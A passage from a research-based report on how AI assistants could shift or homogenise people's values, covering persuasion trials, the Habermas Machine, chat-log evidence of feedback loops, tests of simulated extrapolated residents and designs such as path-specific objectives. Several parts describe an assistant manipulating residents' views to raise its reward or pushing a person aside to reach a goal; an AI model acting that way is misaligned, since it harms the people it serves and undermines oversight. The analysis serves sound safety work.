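| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 experiments, donations to charity | 4.5 months | None that they could detect |

The studies differ in their subjects and measures, so the rows don't form a single curve. But all the claims of lasting moral change are based on follow-ups after two weeks, and in the longer follow-ups most of the effect had gone. Lyu and colleagues also used the same 20 dilemmas each time. They think two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory, but a participant who remembers choosing to have the runaway trolley hit one person instead of five may just repeat her answer. Teng and colleagues say in their abstract that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between their second and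 third ratings was not statistically significant.

The 10-month figure comes from 2,782 people who answered again, out of 4,055 in the first three experiments. On average, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but they checked that the AI's advantage remained after adjusting for who dropped out.

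In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered everyone a new bonus four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

So a single conversation could hardly explain the 10-point rise that the town's assistant found after a year, but a year of conversations might. Suppose each resident talks about the subject once a month and each talk permanently adds 1.9 points. Twelve talks would then add about 23 points. If instead each talk only restores what has faded since the last one, residents would never be more than about 13 points from where they began, and they would slide back once the talks stopped. Hackenburg and colleagues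 list repeated conversations as a question for future work. The council needs an answer to this question most, since hardly anyone talks to an assistant only once.

### Whether people become more alike

Even strong and lasting influence can leave a group as divided as before, or more so. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gives a simple case. A language model argued against people's judgements on two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. About 32% of participants reversed their judgement on one version and 37% on the other. (There was no comparison with counterarguments from a human, so a person might have done as well.)

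Suppose 800 of the town's residents favour a policy and 200 oppose it, and the assistant argues with each of them until a third of each side switches. About 267 people leave the majority and 67 join it, which leaves 600 in favour and 400 against. A third of the residents have changed their minds, but the town is more evenly split than before. A system has to push people towards the same view to produce agreement.

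In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a research review, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that language models make people's expression and thought more alike. A model learns to predict the next word, so it favours common continuations over rare ones, and training on people's approval seems to narrow its style further. They cite evidence that texts written by language models vary less in style and reveal less about an author's age, personality or background. Model-written college essays, for example, resemble those of well-off applicants and differ less from one another. They also cite evidence that styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers.

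These findings are mostly about what models write or trends in what people publish, so they are weaker evidence about what people value. Two people may send the council equally bland letters, one asking it to line the landfill and the other to keep the clinic open. The review goes further and argues that models will narrow how people think, because people absorb the wording and ideas that models suggest. The better evidence of lasting effects on people comes from small trials. In one, students' ideas stayed more alike after they lost access to ChatGPT, but the trial tested creative tasks, not values.

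A model could narrow people's values if its advice kept favouring the same ones. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had three language models choose between two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. GPT-4o, one of the three models, had already labelled the main value behind each option, and human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of 800 labels. Chen and colleagues grouped the labels into four broad values and counted how often the models chose options based on each.

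All three models chose benevolence and connection least often. They preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection in all four forums, although for one model the difference was not significant in one forum. Their preferences varied somewhat by forum, and all three gave more weight to security in a forum of advice for women than in one of career advice.

Chen and colleagues worry that such advice could make people's values more alike, but their tests involved no people, and they don't compare the models' choices with what people chose. Without that comparison, the models' lean is hard to interpret. People may post about a friendship mainly when it has gone wrong. If so, even a sensible adviser who valued connection highly would often tell them to leave. Three separately built models did give similar advice, so a town that bought all three might get less variety than it expected.

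Other findings point away from convergence. In the *DeliberationBench* trial, opinions spread apart slightly, though the result was inconclusive. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots pulled their users apart on moral principles, so a town divided between them could end up more polarised. Recommender systems have been studied for much longer, but the evidence is also mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials in which recommendations hardened people's existing views, other studies that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion. Recommenders tailor what they show to each user, which could divide a population, whereas most chatbots learn from everyone together.

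### The Habermas Machine

The clearest evidence that an AI system can bring people's views together comes from the Habermas Machine, which was openly designed to find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons.

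Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question. The machine drafts a statement for the group, the members criticise it, and the machine writes a revised one. The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* explains that the researchers had trained the machine over several rounds of data collection to maximise the group's approval. This gave it an incentive much like the one that could lead the town's assistant astray.

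Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. But people can endorse a statement without changing their minds. Two residents with positions of 30 and 70 could both endorse "the town should take the future seriously without neglecting present needs" and still be 40 points apart. The more important result is that participants' own positions moved closer together after the deliberation.

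Did the machine manufacture this agreement? The experiments offer three checks, and each answers a different part of the charge.

Some groups shared opinions without the machine's mediation, to test whether reading one another's opinions was enough to bring people together. Those groups did not become less divided. This is good evidence that the mediation works, and therefore that the machine induced the convergence rather than only recording it.

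A machine could also win a group's approval by favoring the majority's position. According to the Harvard summary, the AI statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, and the two didn't differ significantly in how much they included the minority's position. This comparison gives no clear sign that the machine treated minorities worse than a human mediator would, but it can't show that either treated them well.

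The effect might also have depended on who took part. The researchers repeated the experiment with a citizens' assembly, whose members were chosen to reflect the country's population, and again found that mediation reduced disagreement. This makes the effect more credible but doesn't explain why it occurs.

Suppose five residents answer 20, 30, 60, 65 and 75, with a mean of 50, and the machine writes a statement that expresses a weight of 65, close to the majority's view. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the spread halves and the mean rises to 57.5. If the statement had expressed a weight of 50, the spread would also have halved, but the mean would have stayed at 50. Both results could be described as "less divided". In the first case, the two residents with low answers may have found the majority's reasons convincing, or they may have become discouraged when they saw their view reduced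 to a clause. To tell which, the council would need to read the statements and the residents' criticisms of them.

The Habermas Machine compares well with the town's assistant in one respect. Participants wrote down their opinions before seeing any statement, they could object to the drafts, and the published result includes the fact that mediation helped them agree. Their agreement would become spurious if a government later cited it as the British public's considered view without mentioning the machine.

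Critics have questioned the purpose of such agreement more than the data. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Participants who only exchange text with a machine may agree on a statement without learning to deal with one another. Little follow-up research exists to settle this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that, despite much speculation, relatively few studies have tested how well language models support deliberation. The council should also want to know whether mediated groups still agree after several months, since other conversations with AI lose their effect quickly.

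The machine learned from people it was influencing, since group members reacted to its first draft and it used their reactions to write the next. But this happened within a single session on one question. The experiments didn't test what would happen if the researchers kept retraining the machine on groups whose views it had already brought together.

### Looking for the whole loop in chat logs

Researchers can observe that longer loop only in a system that many people use, that changes over time, and that learns from its users. Qiu and colleagues, who also studied this loop with a model of lock-in and simulated town meetings, looked for it in WildChat. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over about a year. The website switched to newer versions from time to time. If these versions had learned from people whom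 earlier versions had influenced, users' messages might lose variety faster after each switch.

The researchers first had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the root, and singled out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure the variety in a set of messages, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from it and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, then

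diversity = [log T − log (average of T/B)] / log T.

Diversity is 1 when every pair comes from opposite ends of the tree, because B then equals T and the average of T/B is 1. Diversity is 0 when all the concepts are identical, because B is then 1. In a hypothetical tree of 10,000 concepts where every pair shares a branch of 100, the average is 100 and diversity is 0.5.

The average makes this measure very sensitive to repetition. In the same tree, suppose that 1% of pairs are identical and all the others have nothing in common. Each identical pair counts as 10,000, so the average is again about 100 and diversity is again about 0.5. A few people sending the same message many times could therefore look like a whole population narrowing its interests. Qiu and colleagues knew that repeated messages were a problem and removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated use. They also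 tried several other measures of diversity.

Over the whole year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. The variety of all concepts fell for both models, though the results for GPT-3.5 depended on the measure. The rise in value-related concepts suggests that using a chatbot doesn't always narrow what people talk about. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes. They also consider whether people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains such a large difference in concepts about values.

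Their evidence for the loop depends mainly on the dates when the website changed versions. They looked for a kink, a point where the trend suddenly turns downwards, because they reasoned that most other influences on users change gradually. On their main measure, they found a kink at all three switches they could test, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. The abstract describes sudden drops in diversity, but the method tests for a change in the slope. The evidence was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 switch, because the kink was not significant on several other measures and was in the opposite direction on one of them.

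They then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the kinks didn't just come from different people arriving. They adjusted for user identity, language, time and other differences. Variety was lower after more version changes in all six combinations of measure and data, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

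Even a clean kink wouldn't show that the loop caused it, because a new version's style, abilities and refusals all change on the same day. People might raise fewer moral subjects because the new version handles them more stiffly, or because it has become so good at something else. Either could happen even if the new version had learned nothing from people the old one influenced. Qiu and colleagues argue that competitors' releases didn't coincide with the switches, which would rule out one rival explanation. They also acknowledge that other changes over time could bias their results, that they don't know why variety fell, and that their evidence is preliminary.

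The logs also record only what people ask a chatbot about, while the council wants to know how varied their values are. A thousand residents could all ask about the landfill in the same week and each hold a different view of it. Qiu and colleagues also couldn't observe what OpenAI trained each version on. They assume that the new versions learned from users similar to those in WildChat, which would complete the feedback loop between users and the model.

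The evidence is weakest for the link from influenced people back to the learner. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in randomised tests of whether chatbots influence individuals, and controlled experiments with the Habermas Machine have shown that an AI system can reduce disagreement within a group. The only evidence on the full loop is one analysis of chat logs with three usable dates. Companies that run chatbots could test the loop far better, because they know what each version learned from and can randomly choose who gets it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could start with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some users.

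## Checking agreement among simulated, better-informed versions of people

An assessor can draw lots among living residents, switch their assistant off and survey them again. She can't do this with the people they would become after a century of thought. Suppose the town's assistant reports that it has extrapolated all 1,000 residents, and that nearly all of them would come to favour future generations. The only evidence of what Vera would think in a hundred years is a simulated Vera, and the assistant built her. So the assessor has to test the simulation, mostly by changing how the assistant runs it and checking whether the result changes too. (The town's figures are again invented.)

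### What the assistant decides for its simulated residents

The simulated Vera meets only the facts and arguments that the assistant gives her, in the order it gives them, whereas the real Vera could look up the county survey, argue with her brother or ignore the assistant for a week. The assistant also chooses whom the simulated Vera spends time with. She may stay sceptical if she spends her evenings with her brother, but be persuaded if she spends them with neighbours who have already been persuaded. A holdout group would not reveal these effects, because only simulated residents change their minds.

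The result can also depend on when the assistant stops the simulation. Suppose the standard deviation of the simulated answers falls from 20 to 9 in the first six months, as everyone takes in the same news about the landfill, then climbs back to 17 by the five-year mark, as people reach different views about what to do. The assistant would report a consensus if it stopped at six months, but a town almost as divided as before if it stopped at five years. Even a seemingly neutral instruction such as "run until opinions settle" could make it stop at six months.

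Running the simulation for longer isn't necessarily safer. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that no extrapolation distance is objectively correct, and that many mistaken assumptions do more damage the further a system extrapolates. The assessor can at least require the builders to choose the stopping point before the run and publish the results for every simulated month.

Bias can also enter without anyone choosing it. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that builders who refused to create conscious beings inside a computer would have to model people less exactly, which might skew the results systematically. He did not yet have an answer.

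### More than one endpoint

Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions of what people would want, each of them satisfactory, might lead to different "self-consistent attractors". These are endpoints where the extrapolated people approve of the definition that produced them. (He also thought that all the definitions might lead to much the same place.)

Suppose the builders try two procedures on the town. The first gives the simulated residents arguments to consider, and they come to value argument and settle on a weight of 45. The second makes them live through simulated floods and droughts, and they come to trust experience and settle on 70. Each group thinks its own procedure was the right way to consult them, so asking them won't help the assessor choose between the two.

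Yudkowsky suggested that the system could survey the possible starting points and ask which one humane philosophers would consider best, but some procedure has to extrapolate the philosophers too. If nothing stood out, he would accept any endpoint that was a good place to live. He added that even well-meaning programmers who include all of humanity face this problem, because "the choice of grounding mechanism makes a difference". His attitude is reasonable for someone who mainly wants a good outcome, but the council asked what the town would think, and 45 and 70 are different answers to that question.

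In *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why the problem is hard to avoid. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value, and looks for a privileged way to idealise someone.

Giving people full information may not be neutral, because a mind that could hold all of it would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the real Joe can't understand, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. The real Joe couldn't use any further fact to determine whether his galactic self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. The order in which people learn things may matter as well. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably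 turns its readers into egoists, so an altruist can't appeal to the facts to decide whether her idealised self should read it.

The builders could instead ask people how they would like to be idealised. But people may be as torn about that as about anything else, and they can be wrong about it. Asking their idealised selves is circular, and the approval of those selves is weak evidence, since someone who had turned Carlsmith into a paperclip maximiser could easily have made him grateful for it. One reader of the essay suggests idealising a person in small steps, with the person at each step having to approve the next, but expects this to stop helping once the obvious mistakes are gone.

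### The same arguments in two orders

Suppose the assistant gives every simulated resident twelve arguments, the six for the future that Ines heard and the six for the present that it left out. The residents' answers start with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. An answer above 50 favours the future, so half the residents start out favouring the future and half favour the present.

In one run, the arguments for the future come first and raise everybody's answer by 36 points. The arguments for the present then lower it by only 10, because residents have made up their minds by then. The middle resident ends at 76, and about 90% favour the future. In another run, the arguments for the present come first and lower everybody's answer by 34 points, and the arguments for the future then raise it by 10. The middle resident ends at 26, and about 88% favour the present. (Answers stop at 0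 and 100, which doesn't affect who is on which side of 50.)

Either run would look like a strong consensus if the council saw it alone, with 90% for the future in one and 88% for the present in the other. But at most 12% of the 1,000 residents favour the future in both runs, and at most 10% favour the present in both, so at least 78% end up on whichever side they heard first. The assessor should also repeat a run with the order unchanged, in case the simulation has a random element. If only 5% of residents switch sides in that repeat, chance doesn't explain the 78%.

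Averaging the two runs wouldn't fix the problem. The average would be 51% for the future, which would suggest an evenly divided town, but most of these simulated residents switch views when the order changes.

The assessor could easily miss the effect by trying random orders. There are 924 ways to arrange which side each argument comes from, and only two of them put all six arguments from one side first. Twenty random orders would have about a 4% chance of including either. The assistant may have used one of those two, so she should run the order it used, the reverse of that order, and the most lopsided orders she can devise. Picking one of 924 arrangements amounts to nearly 10 bits of choice, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Yudkowsky allowed programmers about three tries at a definition of what humanity wants, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and thought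 they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen.

If the order of the arguments decides the result, the council can't rely on the 90% figure, and the fault may lie in the simulator or in the idea of a single considered view. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a language model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Its results suggest that order effects in simulated survey respondents can come from the model itself, and can vary with the model, its release and its standing instructions. The assessor can test whether people show the effect too by giving real residents the same arguments in both orders. If they switch sides as often as their simulated versions, there may be no single view they would reach after hearing everything. If they don't, the simulator needs to be fixed.

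A simulator can also pass the reordering check without judging well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a language model that learned moral argument by rewarding itself. After training, swapping the order of the options in highly ambiguous dilemmas reversed the model's verdict in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgement was hardly better. When given each party's account of a conflict in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, against 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). A simulated Vera might likewise give the same answer under every order because the simulator had become more decisive. The assessor should therefore also change the wording of the arguments and who presents them.

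### Changing the company and the builder

Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would make the simulated people kinder. To see how much of their agreement comes from interacting, the assessor can have the assistant extrapolate each resident alone and then all of them together. If the standard deviation ends at 19 when they reflect alone and at 8 when they talk, nearly all of the convergence depends on the simulated conversations.

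*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) offers a useful design for this check. Some models discuss a moral dilemma with the aim of reaching a consensus, then each rates it privately from 1 to 7. Other models rate the same dilemma without discussion. The private rating matters because the task called for public agreement. Judging by the title, discussion shifts the models towards judging an act by its total consequences.

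Real neighbours persuade one another, so convergence through conversation needn't be a fault. But simulated neighbours have to be about as persuadable as real ones, and two studies suggest they aren't. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) describes "digital twins" of 341 people from an earlier study, built from their demographic and personality data. The twins tended to adopt other people's answers more readily than the real participants had. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated people with the participants in a real deliberative poll and finds something closer to the opposite, as the simulated people discounted arguments attributed to their peers. The two set-ups differ, so both findings may be right, and neither simulation could replace a real discussion.

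Small errors of this kind build up. Suppose real residents move a tenth of the way towards the group's average in each conversation, and simulated ones move a fifth of the way. After five conversations, the standard deviation would fall from 20 to about 12 among real residents, and to about 6.5 among simulated ones.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* warns that simulated people may also change their minds during a discussion without the discussion causing it. The assessor can check for this with a run in which the neighbours talk about something else. Who people talk to may matter too, since opinions moved closer together when people talked to one another in the deliberative polls, but not when Hewitt and colleagues had people talk to chatbots.

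Another team can build its own simulator from its own records. If both teams define reflection the same way and their simulators disagree, at least one simulator is wrong. To test whether the definition matters, the assessor keeps the same simulator and changes only the definition, as with the procedures that led to 45 and 70. If she changed both at once, she couldn't tell which change had caused a difference in the results.

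Agreement between extrapolators is weaker evidence than it seems if they share mistakes. By the formula for correlated estimates, five extrapolators whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and the errors of extrapolators that run on language models with similar training could easily be that correlated. The assessor should also compare their predictions resident by resident. Two extrapolators might both predict an average of 60 but disagree completely about who will favour the future. In that case, at least one of them has very little information about these residents, and the matching averages may come from a general idea of what reflective people think.

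### Predictions that real people can test

All of these checks compare one simulation with another. To compare a simulation with real people, the assessor can ask the assistant to predict what 200 residents will think after a month with the library's leaflet, which covers both sides of the question. She seals the predictions, keeps those residents away from the assistant so that it can't influence them to match its predictions, and surveys them a month later.

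She has to test whether the assistant can predict changes of mind, which is harder than predicting what people think now. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* cites an experiment by Park and colleagues, who used long interviews to build simulated versions of about 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But an accurate record of Vera's current opinions may reveal little about how an argument would change them.

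Suppose 160 of the 200 residents barely move during the month. A program that predicted no change for anybody would score 80%, so the same score from an assistant wouldn't show that it can predict the effects of reflection. The assessor should look mainly at the 40 who did move, and check whether the assistant predicted who would move and in which direction.

Even excellent results over a month are weak evidence of accuracy over a century. Suppose the assistant's prediction for each resident is typically wrong by 3 points and also leans towards the future by a tenth of a point a month. With 200 residents, chance alone would typically put the average error off by about 0.2 points, so a month's results would not reveal the lean. If the lean persisted, it would add 10 points in a little over eight years, as much as the whole rise in the town's first report. Over a century it would add 120 points,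 which is more than the full length of the 100-point scale.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people can check a system's accuracy and competence against the world today, but not a claim about what an idealised humanity would want. In the town, the assessor can test what the assistant tells the simulated residents about seepage, and perhaps what a month of reading does to their opinions.

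Yudkowsky himself advised people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view stands. Yudkowsky exempted the far more capable machine he had in mind, but nothing suggests that the town's assistant qualifies for the exemption.

### The Last Judge

The builders could also have someone review the result before the system acts on it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a person known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would inspect the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could then stop the system but not redesign the future to suit herself.

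He also saw the main objection, that a good outcome might appal the judge. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might have been glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would still have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. In a similar story on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such a machine and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in its output.

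So the judge's horror is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose there are 100 good outcomes and 100 bad ones, and she would be shocked by 90 of the good ones and 99 of the bad ones and reject them. Her rejection would lower the chance that an outcome is good only from 50% to about 48%. Her approval would be much stronger evidence, since ten of the eleven outcomes she accepted would be good, but relying on it would mean discarding 90 of the 100 good outcomes.

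Explaining the outcome to her might reduce the shock. But the system would choose the explanation, and if she had to go through most of the simulated residents' reflection before she could approve of their conclusions, the system could have influenced her in the same way as them, so she would no longer be an outside check. Arbital warns that merely looking inside the simulation could be dangerous, because it might contain material that takes over the viewer's mind. Allowing her to send the builders only one bit doesn't limit what she is exposed to.

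Repeated attempts weaken the check further. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of bad outcomes and the builders present twelve bad ones, the chance that she approves at least one is about 11%. The builders might also lose patience. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes sensible people who fear a rival project and disable a judge that keeps refusing because they assume it is faulty.

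An extrapolated judge might be less easily shocked. Arbital proposes a vote by the extrapolated selves of everyone who contributed to the project, in which they could accept or reject the result but not edit it. The system would first remove any worry about this vote from the people it was extrapolating, so that the vote wouldn't influence the result it was meant to check. But removing that worry alters the simulated people further, and someone has to trust that the alteration is sound.

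The larger problem is that the extrapolated judge may share the mistake she is there to catch. If the builders misunderstand what a human mind is, and use the same misunderstanding to simulate both the residents and the judge, she may see nothing wrong. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* also describes how this could get worse if the builders add a rule that seems sensible, requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced her. This rule favours someone like Dave, who approves of any procedure that results in Dave. If a more reflective version of Steve, the original person, would have objected to that bias, the rule excludes that version. Dave may then end up speaking for the real Steve, who doesn't protest because he hasn't noticed the problem.

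A judge can still be useful, because she might well notice an obvious failure, such as the simulated residents having turned into potted plants. The same critique compares the judge to a seatbelt, which protects a careful driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

### If every check gave the same answer

Suppose the simulated residents settle near 60 whatever the order, the company, the starting procedure or the builder, the one-month predictions come true, and a judge approves. The assessor could then rule out many ways the assistant might have produced the result. But all the procedures might still share something that pushes people towards 60, and varying them wouldn't reveal it. For example, every builder might count more impartial reasoning as an improvement, and impartial reasoning may tend to favour people who don't yet exist.

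The alternative explanation is that the residents' values do point to 60, but not everyone accepts that there is such an answer to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and says that people have the rich, particular moralities of their own cultures. If that is right, the council would learn from the matching results about a tradition of idealising people that the builders share.

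Carlsmith also questions whether an idealised self has authority over the actual person. He thinks a person could reject their ideal self even if every procedure led to the same one. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that this would be one more fact about the friend, who would still have to choose how to respond to it. Similarly, the residents could believe that they would favour 60 after a century of reflection and still vote for 45.

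He does expect even idealised selves that disagree to share some views, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats. Similarly, the residents who settled on 45 and those who settled on 70 might all refuse to let the landfill poison the wells. Yudkowsky thought it should take less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer people into one. The council would therefore need much less agreement among the simulations to justify protecting the wells than to justify writing a weight of 60 into its budget.

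## Designing the system so that agreement keeps its value as evidence

The council can use all these checks to judge how far to trust an assistant that already exists. The builders could have made the assessor's job easier by choosing one of the designs that limit how much an assistant can affect the evidence it later collects. Each design has a drawback, usually that the assistant learns less from residents or helps them less.

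### Learning from views recorded before contact

The simplest protection is to survey everyone before launch and have the assistant serve those answers from then on. In the town, it would work for residents with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, whatever they said later. Sending Colin three hundred reminders would not change the record, where he stays at 30. (The town's figures are still invented.)

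But the record would also leave out what Vera learned. The assistant would keep serving someone who thought that nothing the town did could matter in a century. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the start. If he endorsed his own unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

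A fixed record doesn't stop a system from changing people either. Suppose the builders record Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The system then does best by showing him conspiracy theories forever, and by converting him back if he recovers. Updating the record wouldn't help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more of the same. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

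*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models what happens when personal assistants hold people to their past values. At each step, a person's values V move towards the assistant's record of them, M, and towards the values that would best suit her present circumstances, E:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V).

If the record never changes, she settles at (αM + wE)/(α + w). With the paper's default strengths (α = 0.1 and w = 0.05), a resident whose record says 50 and whose circumstances point to 80 ends up at 60. If the assistant updates its record at a rate λ while circumstances keep drifting, her values lag behind her circumstances by (α + λ)/(λw) steps of drift. The lag is 40 steps at the default rate of 0.1 and 220 steps at a tenth of that rate, compared with 20 if she had no assistant.

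The paper proves that a stronger pull always makes this worse, but its assumptions largely guarantee the result. In the basic model, an assistant can influence people only by pulling them towards their past values, so it can't, for example, tell anyone about a leaking landfill. The council could also avoid the pull by keeping the old survey out of the assistant's conversations and using it only to set the budget.

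### Fixing in advance what counts as evidence

A frozen record is one way to make learning uninfluenceable, meaning that the assistant can discover what people value but can't alter what it will conclude. Armstrong and colleagues offer a more flexible way. In their example of the reward in an envelope, they tell the system to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

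To apply this to any learning process, the builders choose a default policy in advance. For each possible world w, they work out which histories h the default policy would lead to and what the learning process would conclude from each:

P(R given w) = the sum, over all histories h, of P(h given the default policy and w) × P(R given h).

The system's real actions don't appear in this formula. They can only help it find out which world it is in.

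Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on the example of the child who asks a parent about a career. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was defined as whatever she would say. In one test, the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The new agent went directly to the money and scored 9.9, while the ordinary agent asked the mother first and scored 9.5. In another, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Judged by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the new agent.

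The comparison favours the new agent partly because the mother's answer is the standard for both agents. If the default policy had led to the father, his answer would have been the standard. The builders still have to decide whose answer is the standard, although the method stops the system from making that choice itself.

In the town, the builders could tell the assistant to find the answers that residents would have given next December without it. The holdout group would then be its main evidence. In the worked trial, that group finished with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 18, so the assistant would report those figures even if its users had a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 10. But if users talk to their neighbours in the holdout group, the assistant can still influence its evidence. The builders also need to define the question, the residents and what counts as an answer,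 and Armstrong and colleagues warn that even "asking" and "parent" may be hard to define fully. The council would lose much of its freedom to revise these definitions later.

Uninfluenceable learning does more to keep the assistant's influence out of its findings than to stop it from influencing residents. Suppose the assistant correctly concludes that residents would have favoured 52 without its influence, but they are about to vote for 45. If the assistant is scored on how close the budget comes to 52, it would gain by changing their votes.

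### Removing the reward for changing people

Another design lets the assistant talk to people but doesn't reward it for improvements that come from changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it.

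A causal diagram shows where the incentive comes from. Let A be the assistant's action, S the ordinary state of the town (its roads, landfill and budget), Z the residents' views and R the assistant's reward. An arrow means that one thing affects another. Residents' satisfaction depends on both what they get and what they want, so the action can raise the reward by two routes:

A → S → R

A → Z → R.

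The assistant can have an incentive to control residents' views only if the diagram contains a path from A through Z to R. Talking to people affects them, so nobody can remove the arrow from A to Z in real life, but Farquhar and colleagues remove it when calculating the reward. They score each action using its real effects on S, but with Z as it would have been under some default action. They also leave out the arrows from S to Z, because the assistant could otherwise gain by changing residents' views indirectly, such as by mending roads to make them forget about the landfill.

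With the budget fixed at a weight of 60, the town's average dissatisfaction was 5 points. The assistant's campaign reduced it to 1 by moving residents' answers to a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Path-specific scoring calculates dissatisfaction from the answers residents would have given without the campaign, so it stays at 5 and the assistant gains nothing. If the assistant instead helped the council settle on a budget weight of 50, dissatisfaction would fall to 4 and the assistant would get the credit.

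Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The robot gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, the town's assistant could respond when residents changed their minds, but it would gain nothing by changing their minds itself.

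To calculate the reward, the builders need to know what residents' views would have been. They can simulate a default policy they trust, apply a rule for how views normally develop, or assume views stay as they are now. Even a holdout group can't fully show what those views would have been, because its members live in a town the assistant may have changed through the budget. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't generally determine these effects, so the builders must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

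The main weakness is that a system can change people without any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their simulated recommender doesn't meet this condition, because users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The town's views aren't stable in this sense either, since an assistant that only reported averages could make residents' views converge without an incentive to. The council would therefore still need a holdout group.

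### Charging the system for the changes it causes

Builders can also penalize influence, whether or not the system had an incentive to exert it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. Before anyone uses a new recommender, they use the model to forecast how it would change users' preferences. They then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes the designers trust not to be a problem.

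They use two baselines. One is the preferences users started with. The other is the preferences users would develop if the recommender showed them random items, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The recommender then maximises

value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-item preferences,

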